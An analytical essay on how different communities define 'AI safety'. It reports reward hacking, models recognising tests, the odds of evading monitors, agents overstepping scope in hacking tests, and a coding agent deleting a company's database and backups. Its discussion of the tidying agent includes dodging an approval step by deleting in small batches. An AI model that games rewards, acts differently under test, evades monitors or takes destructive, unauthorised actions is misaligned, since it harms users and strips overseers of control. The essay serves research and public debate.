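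The old categories of abuse became policies for using models. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a Safeguards team writes the rules, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* names child safety, election integrity and cybersecurity among the critical areas. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, so it governs what people do with the model, as a social network's rules govern what people post. The Safeguards team also tests models against the topics in the policy. Anthropic lists this "policy vulnerability testing" separately from its research on alignment and on emergent risks, such as AI systems that do AI research autonomously.

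A company that runs an image generator might, for example, ban fabricated images of election candidates. The policy team first decides whether an obvious cartoon counts. One classifier then checks the user's request for a candidate's name, and another checks the finished picture for a candidate's face. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weak points, might describe a candidate without using the name, or make the request in another language. The team uses the attacks that succeed to improve the policy and the classifiers, and suspends users who keep trying to make banned images. Cloud companies now sell this kind of filtering as a guardrail service.

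Some of the best tools from social networks did not carry over to chatbots. On a social network, abusers quickly learned to misspell slurs or put text inside images, so moderators came to rely more on behaviour than on content. Forum AI gives the example of a misinformation classifier that barely uses the content of a post and relies instead on how fast and in what pattern people share it. A conversation between one user and a chatbot has no sharing pattern, although companies can still look for coordinated behaviour across accounts.

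Image generators also undermine hash matching, which platforms use to recognise known abuse images. A hash is a digital fingerprint computed from the picture, and platforms have none on file for a newly generated image.

There is also no post to take down, because the model writes each answer on the spot. Forum AI therefore wants companies to focus on training the model to respond well and to use an output filter only as a last resort. If the filter catches many bad answers, something went wrong earlier. Forum AI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells evaluations that feed into training. It is still notable that a moderation veteran's view ended up closer to that of alignment researchers than to that of the cloud certification exams.

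The phrase "trust and safety" has begun to cover the model's own behaviour as well as user abuse. AI Alliance's *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, a guide for people who build AI applications, applies it to false statements and leaks of company data, which can happen without an abusive user. It recommends testing and filtering at every stage, on the grounds that techniques for preventing these faults by design are still immature.

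### What 43 experts expected from generative AI

The most detailed recent evidence of how the field sees AI comes from *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). Between March 2024 and January 2025, the researchers held five six-hour workshops with 43 experts from 15 countries, drawn from industry, universities and civil society. Each workshop covered one domain: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism.

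Participants wrote about memorable experiences with generative AI, heard a talk on how it works, and described changes they expected within one or two years. They then discussed how attackers might use generative AI. Finally, they wrote an optimistic story, set two years in the future, in which defenders used it to reduce harm.

The main finding was that generative AI helps both attackers and defenders. The experts may well be right, but some of that balance probably came from the workshop design, because the researchers asked them about attackers and then asked for a positive ending. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that their activities may have influenced participants and that one group per domain can't represent a whole field. Four of the five researchers work at Google, which also hosted the workshops.

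A romance scammer who once messaged a few people by hand can now supervise a dashboard of chatbots that message many more. Teenagers with no technical skill can use "nudification" apps. A propagandist can produce the same false story in ten languages from one prompt. A child safety expert said the workload was growing by as much as a couple of hundred percent a year in some cases, while resources stagnated.

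The domains differed in how much they expected to change:

- Child safety experts expected the most disruption, because attackers can now make an unlimited number of images that match no known hash.
- Scam experts expected an existing arms race to speed up, with both sides gaining.
- Election experts expected a fairly modest effect, because false claims had already overwhelmed their defences.

Defenders hoped that AI would handle the easy decisions, moderate in languages they had no staff for, and spare reviewers the most traumatic material. A hate and harassment expert worried that if AI removed the obvious hate speech cheaply, executives might fire the people who understood coded language.

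An expert on violent extremism described chatbots that don't fit the picture of attackers and defenders. Nobody had built them to radicalise anyone, but they were so supportive that they encouraged users who said they wanted to carry out an attack. Both the user's intention and the system's tendency to agree were harmful. Kelley and colleagues place the prevention of such sycophancy, and of models misinterpreting their goals, under responsible AI, which they describe as working upstream of trust and safety, and they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* there. Under this division of labour, a trust and safety team deals with the user who has been encouraged, while a different team has to fix the training.

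Participants also worried that distant threats were taking attention from present ones. One complained about the time and money going into "how we're going to get AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). That complaint was at least as much about companies' ambitions to build such systems as about research on making them safe.

### Four communities side by side

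Stamos's Stanford course teaches AI safety as part of trust and safety. In Stanford's *Reading Syllabus*, it takes up two sessions, alongside others on harassment, terrorism and scams. In the opening AI safety lecture, Stamos treats the phrase as an umbrella term and compares four communities:

| Community | Focus | Time frame | Key question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Existential risk and AGI | 4–25 years | Will AI kill us? |
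| Fairness | Bias and accountability | Current systems | Does AI discriminate? |
| Trust and safety | Platform abuse and moderation | Immediate | How do people misuse AI? |
| AI security | Attacks and exploitation | Operational | How can people hack AI? |

The comparison helps tell the groups apart, but it makes alignment look more remote than Stamos's own definition does. A chatbot that flatters a user who is planning violence is already failing to pursue its designers' goals. Cloud developers have no row of their own and would probably have to draw on the last two rows.

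Stamos's companion table sorts problems by who or what causes the harm. The causes include systems that pursue the wrong goals, systems that fail, people who use AI as a tool, for example for fraud, and widespread adoption, which could put many people out of work. The encouraging chatbot would be hard to place in the table because it involves both a dangerous person and a faulty system. The course mostly covers harm by people. In the lecture on tech companies, Stamos concedes that generative AI disrupts the field's usual framework of actors, behaviours and content, because the actor may now be the AI system.

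### The case for learning from platforms

Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, argues that AI safety researchers are facing many problems that trust and safety teams have spent two decades on. Antonina Vykhrest worked on safety at TikTok before joining the French Center for AI Safety. She draws five lessons from platforms:

- Put experts on society and on particular harms in the same teams as engineers.
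- Build safety in from the start, because adding it later costs more and works less well.
- Publish failures before somebody leaks them.
- Prepare for harms that nobody predicted.
- Involve the people whom a system may hurt.

Part of her argument is that platforms learned these lessons slowly. Companies hosted Islamic State material for years before they set up a shared database of terrorist content. AI is spreading much faster than social networks did, so waiting for each company to learn separately would do more harm.

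Trust and safety teams also know the victims of the abuse they handle. In the workshops by Kelley and colleagues, one child safety expert recognised the person in a set of newly generated abuse images, who had been a victim years earlier and was by then an adult. An engineer working from a list of harm categories could easily miss that a synthetic image can harm a real person again. The teams are also used to adversaries who study a filter and change their behaviour to get round it, so they have good reason to distrust a system even if it recently passed its tests.

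Trust and safety teams have found it hard to apply rules consistently at scale, a problem that also affects alignment. Willner recalled asking 12 Facebook employees, who had reviewed child abuse material for a year, to classify it without talking to each other. They agreed only about 40% of the time. This is one person's recollection of an informal exercise, but people often teach AI models how to behave by labelling or ranking examples, and a model trained on inconsistent labels learns from the inconsistency. Willner thinks public debate focuses too much on whose values a platform should follow. Facebook easily decided that mothers could post breastfeeding photos, but struggled to make thousands of moderation decisions reflect that policy.

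Tolerating a certain rate of failure is harder to carry over. A team can accept missing 50 messages a day when each does limited damage and the classifier can be improved tomorrow, but not when one failure could leave people unable to correct the system. If an AI system made 20 attempts to get around its controls, and a monitor had an independent 95% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one attempt would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Teams also cannot use sampling to estimate the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. Stamos tells students to ask whether their metrics will "cope with rare, important failures".

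The methods also depend on the abuser being separate from the service. A platform can ban a fraudster without affecting other users. But if the fault is in the model, every copy has it, and the failures may happen all at once instead of at a steady daily rate.

People in trust and safety can fairly reply that they already deal with irreversible harm, including suicide, murder and child abuse, and do not apply one error rate to everything. TSPA advises reviewers to lean towards acting when there is an imminent risk of serious physical harm, even if they make several false accusations for every case they would otherwise miss. In the example of 20 attempts, a monitor that caught 99.9% of attempts would cut the chance of at least one succeeding to about 2%. Teams also restrict risky features, such as live streaming, for users who have misused them, and the same approach could limit what an agent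 may do until it has a good record.

Vykhrest accepts that alignment and autonomous systems pose new technical problems. She still holds that "perfection is impossible, but preparedness is achievable". That is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands a guarantee, since alignment researchers can't offer one either. She uses "preparedness" to mean detecting harm, responding to it and learning from it. But after a loss of control, people might detect the harm and be unable to respond. Trust and safety methods are therefore more useful for catching the smaller failures that might lead to a loss of control than for dealing with one.

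## How alignment researchers define safety

Alignment researchers consider an AI system safe if it pursues the goals its designers intended, even when nobody is checking, and if people can still correct it when it doesn't. They study harm that nobody intended, whereas trust and safety teams mostly handle harm that someone causes deliberately.

The worry that people might be unable to correct a system comes from an argument about how training affects very capable models. Good evidence now supports some steps of the argument, but others are still forecasts.

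### From training to loss of control

The shop's refund agent, which its developer trained to earn high customer ratings, illustrates most of the argument:

1. Developers reward behaviour that they can measure. The shop can count ratings, but it has no direct measure of good judgment about refunds.
2. What they reward can differ from what they want. Customers also give high ratings for refunds they had no right to.
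3. A capable system may pursue the difference. The agent finds out which claims nobody checks and is most generous with those.
4. It may behave well because somebody is testing it. The agent recognises the auditor's sample orders and follows the rules on them.
5. With enough capability and autonomy, the system may put the error beyond correction. A shop can switch off its refund agent, so this step is about far more capable systems that do far more important work.

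Rewarding what one can measure is common. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback is useful because people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. The method therefore rewards whatever the judges approve of, including answers that only look right.

The gap between what developers reward and what they want has the strongest experimental support. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known case in which a program at OpenAI learned to play a boat-racing game. Its reward was the game's score, and it learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly because this scored more than finishing the race. More recently, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the government, accidentally gave a model a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually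 tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor can miss some cases.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a video game where the player had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past the coin to the far end. Getting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the score could not show which goal the program had learned.

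These examples show systems exploiting a score or learning the wrong lesson within one task, but the argument depends on a system pursuing its goal over a long period and in many settings. Nick Bostrom's version adds that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down, because both would help it achieve that goal. A sceptic can reply that a model trained on many thousands of short tasks may pick up many separate habits without forming a long-term plan. I don't think the boat and coin examples settle this.

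Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in twenty would misbehave when unobserved, and that a test catches every such model that doesn't recognise it. If these models recognise the test 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model would misbehave from 5% to about 1%. If they recognise it 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.5%, so the developer learns almost nothing. Researchers have begun to measure how often real models recognise tests.

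Loss of control is still a forecast. In the incidents that AISI and Anthropic published in 2026, people found out what had happened and could still act on it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and then resumed most of the work. The reason to worry anyway is that companies keep giving agents more to do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists critical national infrastructure, finance and AI safety research among the settings where agents may work. Safety research matters most to the argument, because an agent with a hidden fault could be helping to check its successors for the same fault.

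### Supervising systems that outperform people

Scalable oversight addresses the first half of the argument, that developers can reward only what they can judge. Judging gets harder as models do work that their supervisors could not. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes a 2003 calculation about black holes that was too laborious for physicists to finish. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed it largely on its own. A supervisor can hardly redo such a calculation every time they have to decide whether to reward or penalise a model's physics.

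In mathematics, software can sometimes check an AI system's work. Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Most work has no such checker. One proposal for the rest is debate, in which a second system, often a copy of the first, challenges the answer, the first defends it, and the supervisor judges who won. A physicist who can't check four hundred steps might still be able to judge the one step that the two copies disagree about. Debate helps only if the truth is easier to defend than a clever falsehood and the copies don't make the same mistake.

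Companies already use AI to supervise AI, because there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search for cases where Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake left the models connected.

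Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, staff later found a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad or worse.

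Some automation was unavoidable, since reading all 481 million transcripts at a minute each would have taken about 4,000 people a year. But finding four known incidents again is a weak test of the search, because a reviewer that caught only 80% of such incidents would still catch all four about 41% of the time. The reviewer was also a Claude model judging other Claude models, and a blind spot they shared would not show up in the results.

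### Looking inside the model

Interpretability might show what a model is responding to even when its behaviour looks fine. Anthropic used it on Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards for approved organisations. LessWrong user cheema discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

An automated audit put each model through many situations. For each transcript, an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

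This is direct evidence for one part of the testing step, since these models seem to recognise tests and act on that. It doesn't show that they behave better as a result. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the suspicion's effect on behaviour, and finds the wording unclear even on how common the suspicion is.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, which would make the audit too reassuring. It might also behave more recklessly because it assumes nothing in a test is real. The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests are at least consistent with recklessness, because those models had been told that everything was simulated. Anthropic instructs Claude that it may say when it suspects a test, but should act as if the consequences may be real.

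### Testing what a model tends to do

Many safety tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. Alignment researchers also want to know its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it has several options, because models with the same capabilities may behave differently.

AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's skill at a standard computer security exercise, retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

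Nine out of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. It is also a poor guide to ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and few customers ask for a break-in. The count alone doesn't show whether a model mistook real organisations for part of the exercise or knew they were real and carried on. Better instructions might fix the mistake, but a model that knowingly carried on would have a fault in its goals, which is what alignment researchers fear most.

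Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases of unintended actions, which occurred in the company's own work as well as in testing. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. These cases support the claim that capable agents overstep their instructions, but they are not evidence of a long-term plan.

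### How the evidence adds up

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to combine this kind of evidence into an overall judgment. It argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, because a model would have to have a serious fault that testers missed, be able to act on it covertly, and get past the company's monitoring and other defences.

In the report, Anthropic rates a severe hidden fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely". This judgment is based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad ones, the details of the training process and the results of alignment tests. No single piece of evidence is decisive, so the case depends on the combination, which is weaker if the pieces share a flaw. For example, if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which the report lists as a limitation, both the good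 record of earlier models and the latest test results become less reassuring. Anthropic is also less confident that it could contain a fault that is present everywhere than one that appears only in certain situations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty after the hacking incidents. In November the company kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but complained that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes".

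Outside checks on these judgments are still limited. Three METR researchers reviewed the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

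*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, found that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. A "low" rating that relies partly on monitoring therefore needs regular revision, even if the models' goals stay the same.

### Why some researchers reject the word "safety"

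Researchers who accept most of this argument still disagree about what to call their work. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2014 agenda on aligning superintelligence, objects to being called an AI safety researcher because he thinks "safety" covers only part of the problem. A system that did nothing useful would be safe, and so would a company that never took a risk, but he wants AI to make the long-term future go very well, which in his view includes eventually building superintelligence.

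Soares would call a highly capable AI system "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, a far greater risk than any aviation engineer would accept. He doesn't ask for proof or certainty. He sets the bar this low because he thinks current methods are nowhere near meeting it, and that a team able to meet it with a powerful and useful system could probably reduce the risk much further fairly easily. Readers who find his forecast too gloomy can still accept his point about the word "safe", which does suggest a system that merely avoids trouble.

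Many people, including people at Amazon, now use "alignment" to mean making today's models helpful and well behaved. But a model can follow instructions well in conversation and still have learned something unwanted that shows only in unusual situations. Someone who hears that a company has "aligned" its model could easily mistake a product improvement for a solution to this harder problem.

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, David Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at AISI, described himself as an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. Researchers had promoted the term "AI existential safety" because "AI safety" had become so broad.

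The broad meaning now has official backing. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a series of reports on the science of AI risk. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), lists more than 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the report covers everything from deepfakes and manipulation to job loss and "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that seem to grow out of long conversations with a chatbot.

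Misaligned behaviour is one of many subjects in the report, though it has become more prominent. Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, told Transformer that some concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in the most advanced models.

According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the International AI Safety Report deals with general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of task. It therefore does not cover all harm from AI. A program built only to screen job applicants could discriminate against thousands of people and still fall outside the report's main subject.

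### The case for a separate name

The best reason to keep a separate name for the alignment problem is that a capable model might behave differently because an engineer is testing it. A spam filter doesn't do this, although fraudsters change their behaviour to get round it. A high pass rate is therefore weaker evidence about a model's goals than about a filter's accuracy, and calling both "safety" hides that difference.

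A separate name also makes neglect easier to see. A company that spent its entire safety budget on content filters could truthfully report that it invests heavily in AI safety. It would be harder for the company to claim that it invests heavily in research into whether its models behave differently when unobserved. The filters might be worth the money, but they would not show whether the models do this.

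Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against limiting AI safety to catastrophic risks from future systems. They would include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and economic damage, and judge each project on its merits. They worry that the narrower definition sidelines researchers who study social harms. This is a more careful version of the old complaint that superintelligence, which may never exist, distracts from present problems such as biased systems that deny people jobs or loans.

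Alignment researchers can reply that they define their problem by its cause, not by how large the harm is or when it happens. The chatbots that encouraged would-be attackers are a present-day case, and AISI's hacking test affected real people. Some alignment research also helps with present harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that certain kinds of discrimination depend on how an algorithm reaches its decision, which its outputs alone may not reveal. Interpretability could help with this kind of discrimination as well as with models that hide their goals.

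That reply is a better argument for the name than for any particular share of the funding. Funders have to choose, because a researcher who spends a year on deceptive models can't spend that year on biased lending. To compare the two, funders would need to weigh how bad each harm is, how likely it is and how much another year of work would reduce it. They can study past decisions to assess biased lending. They also have evidence about models that cheat, recognize tests or overstep their instructions, but they still have to judge how likely these behaviors are to lead to a loss of control that nobody can correct.

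## Whether one definition can serve all three groups

Recent papers offer three answers to what "AI safety" should mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, would limit safety to unintended harm and leave attacks to security. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, hold that nobody can judge safety without first specifying the system, its use and its hazards. An accident with no attacker and no offensive text is a good test of all three answers, because it doesn't clearly belong to any one of the groups that use the phrase.

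### The deleted backups

Suppose a small company asks an AI agent to tidy its customer database and free up storage. The agent deletes temporary files and duplicate tables, then the largest old files it can find, which happen to be the company's only backups. It truthfully reports that it has freed 40% of the disk. A week later the disk fails, and the company can't restore its records.

Something similar but faster happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which runs a platform for rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups with one call to the company's cloud provider. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*,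 Crane complained that the provider asked for no confirmation, that the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data, and that the agent had far more access than it needed. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, lists the case under both "safety" and "robustness & digital security".

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this kind of accident by running four agent products through 500 harmless-looking tasks, about 7,500 runs in all. In one task, a user casually asks the agent to clean up a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. Most existing tests would miss this. A test of ability would give full marks because the junk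 is gone, and tests for prompt injection or harmful content would not catch it because the task involves neither an attacker nor harmful content.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checked separately whether agents finished a task and whether they caused a particular harm while doing it. On average, the agents finished 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm. One agent, asked to write a script that merged two files and could run again without merging them twice, met the requirement by emptying the second file. The researchers chose tasks that had already led other agents to cause harm, so the 37% doesn't show how often agents avoid harm in ordinary use, but it does show that a high completion rate can hide harm.

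Here is how five kinds of specialist or tool would deal with the invented company's lost backups:

| Viewpoint | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Nothing. Neither the request nor the agent's report contains forbidden text. | Lets both through. |
| Abuse team | An authorised customer made an ordinary request and broke no rule. | Closes the case, or passes it to the engineers. |
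| Security team | There was no intruder, but the agent could delete files it had no need to touch. | Cuts the agent's permissions and moves the backups to a separate account. |
| Safety engineer | Nobody had listed "agent destroys the only good copy" as a hazard. | Estimates how likely and how bad it is, then adds an approval step and regular tests of the backups. |
| Alignment researcher | The agent did what the words asked and missed what the owner wanted. | Reruns the task with different wording, checks whether the agent had identified the files as backups, and looks for a cause in its training. |

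The filter and the abuse team have nothing to act on, though neither has failed at its job. The company could combine all the other responses. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage, a list of hazards would have revealed the problem beforehand, and better training would help in jobs where an agent needs broad permissions.

### Counting all research that reduces harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as a property of research projects that depends only on what each project aims to do. They think many researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but don't follow it in practice. To explain the difference, they use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept, which actually determines what they include. For instance, a manager might sincerely say that promotion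 depends on merit but only promote people who stay late.

Most of their evidence is quotations. Wikipedia's article on AI safety defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Some researchers use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, although the second phrase covers only very capable systems. These examples show that the narrower usage exists, but not how common it is. Wikipedia's definition also emphasises existential risks without excluding other harms.

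*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted 6,442 conference papers into safety and ethics by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The two fields look separate, though perhaps less than that figure suggests. By the same keyword method, 51% of authors with at least two papers had a record that mixed the two subjects.

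One reason Harding and Kirk-Giannini give for openly adopting the broad concept is that it explains what existing safety research has in common. Interpretability and resistance to attack matter for both present and future systems, and a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Limiting the field to future catastrophes would split up this related work.

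Their other reason is practical. They imagine one research community that ranks projects only by how much harm each is expected to prevent, another that considers only catastrophic harm, and a third that accepts only engineering methods. They expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out some good projects before comparing them.

This is almost true by definition, as long as the unrestricted community ranks projects well. But real funders have no reliable list of how much harm each project would prevent, and a specialised field may judge its own projects better than a general one would. Harding and Kirk-Giannini address a related worry, that research on catastrophe would lose out. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. They suspect that it would not be more valuable than other work, but give no estimate.

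The broad concept works well as a heading for a conference or a grant programme, but it leaves out work on who should hold power over AI and work that seeks justice for people already harmed. It clearly includes research into why agents delete backups, whatever the method, but it doesn't help the company decide whom to call. Because it defines a field of research, it also covers little of the daily work of a certified developer or a content moderator.

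### Separating accidents from attacks

Lin and colleagues want to distinguish AI safety more sharply from AI security. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Alice sends the amount 250 with a checksum of 7, the sum of its digits. (Real checksums use better formulas.) If noise on the line turns 250 into 290, Bob adds up the digits, gets 11 and knows that something went wrong. The checksum is a safety measure that detects accidental errors, but an attacker who changes the amount to 900 can also change the checksum to 9. To prevent this, Alice needs a security measure such as a message authentication code, which she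 computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob share. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for the altered amount.

The deleted backups are clearly a safety failure by this definition. Lin and colleagues also put misaligned goals and existential risk under safety, so the definition covers what alignment researchers mean by the word. But the company's quickest remedy is to restrict what the agent can access, and the paper lists access control under security. The same restriction would have helped if an attacker had caused the deletion by hiding an instruction in a file. The definition is therefore more useful for investigating a failure than for deciding who should prevent the next one.

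Not all security specialists limit security to attacks, either. Huang (2024), a Cloud Security Alliance article also titled *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, defines security as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, and lists secure backups under availability. A team using this definition would have been responsible for the company's backups all along.

Misuse is harder to classify. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a convincing letter means harm but doesn't attack the chatbot. Lin and colleagues put deliberate misuse under security, which would make most of a trust and safety team's AI work security work. But they also list content moderation filters as safety tools. A moderator who adopted their terms would have to decide whether each blocked request was an accident or an attack.

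The checksum example also raises a problem for alignment. A checksum is enough for noise because noise doesn't react to it. A badly trained model could react to its safeguards by learning to recognise tests or get around a monitor, even though no person intends any harm. This would be a safety problem under the definition, but it would need the kind of protection that works against an attacker. Whether the source of the harm adapts to the safeguard may matter more than whether anybody intended the harm.

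### Safety of a stated system

Engineers who work on aircraft or power stations would hesitate to call the tidying agent safe or unsafe until they knew where it would run and what it could delete. Khlaaf and Myers West start from the usual engineering definition of safety, the absence of intolerable risk. To apply it, engineers list the hazards (conditions that can lead to harm) and estimate how likely and severe each one is. They then compare the result with a threshold society has accepted for that use.

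Aviation regulators approve specific aircraft designs against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military uses, argue that a general AI benchmark likewise can't show that a model is fit to help choose targets. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, makes the same point about schools and hospitals, which tolerate very different harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that benchmarks with fixed scores neglect the likelihood and severity of harm.

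With invented numbers, the method works like this for the tidying agent. Suppose a company runs 2,000 tidying jobs a year and the agent wrongly tries to delete a needed backup in 5% of them, or 100 times. An approval step should stop it. Engineers grade such protections by how often they fail when needed, on a scale called Safety Integrity Levels:

- At level 2, the protection fails at most 1% of the time, so the company could lose a backup once a year.
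- At level 4, it fails at most 0.01% of the time, so the company could expect to lose one about once a century.

Agreeing on a definition of safety would not settle who decides how much risk is acceptable. Losing a backup once a year might be tolerable for a hobby club but not for a hospital. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to set risk thresholds for critical systems, and they accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of setting their own.

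They also object to treating alignment as safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses a self-driving car to explain why. "Get into the correct lane before a turn" is a system requirement, because it describes what the car is for. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve sharply. A car could always meet the first requirement and still cause a crash.

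For the database, "free up storage" is the system requirement. A safety requirement might be "never delete a copy unless another tested copy exists elsewhere". The company needs this rule even if its agent follows instructions perfectly, because the owner may give a careless instruction. This is a good reason not to treat alignment as the whole of safety, but a weaker reason to put alignment outside safety, as Khlaaf does. Khlaaf also says that safety must deal with failures that arise as a system tries to meet its purpose, and an agent that has learned the wrong goal would cause such failures.

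General-purpose models are an awkward case because a developer has to decide whether to release one before anybody knows all its uses. Khlaaf proposes describing the conditions in which a system should work properly, an idea from self-driving cars, and assessing hazards under those conditions. This could cover some of alignment researchers' concerns, because models are also used in test laboratories, and an engineer can list "the model reaches a real network during a hacking test" as a hazard.

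The arithmetic for the approval step is less reliable for a capable agent, because it assumes the step fails at a known rate regardless of what the agent does. If the agent learns that it can avoid approval by deleting files in small batches, the failure rate could be close to 100%. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous agents. Safety engineers can still ask useful questions about such agents, but they can't simply carry over failure rates from other machines.

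*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) holds that safety depends on the context of use, and concludes from this that AI safety ought to focus on harms happening now, especially to marginalised communities. The focus on current harms needs its own argument, since an engineer can also state a use and a hazard for a system that is still being planned.

None of the three proposals suits every purpose. The broad definition works well for naming a field, and asking about intent helps investigators find a cause. For claims about a product, the engineers' rule is best. A company that calls its agent "safe" should be able to say which agent it means, what the agent is doing, and which harms the claim covers.

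### Disagreements about words

One can test whether a disagreement is only verbal by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Suppose a follower of Lin calls the lost backups a safety failure and a follower of Huang calls them a security failure. Both agree that nobody attacked the company, that the agent had too much access and that the backups were badly stored, so they disagree only about what to call the failure.

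Amazon's and Google's different labels for misuse are a similar case. The question of whether alignment is part of safety or a prerequisite for it is also similar, to some extent. Such disagreements can still do damage, for instance if two teams each assume the other handles backups, but a company can settle them by writing down who does what.

Other disagreements would survive any change of vocabulary, because they are about what will happen or what works.

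### How likely severe loss of control is

No definition of "AI safety" can settle whether existential risks from AI are likely enough to deserve urgent work. Many alignment researchers think they are, while Khlaaf and Myers West call these risks "speculative".

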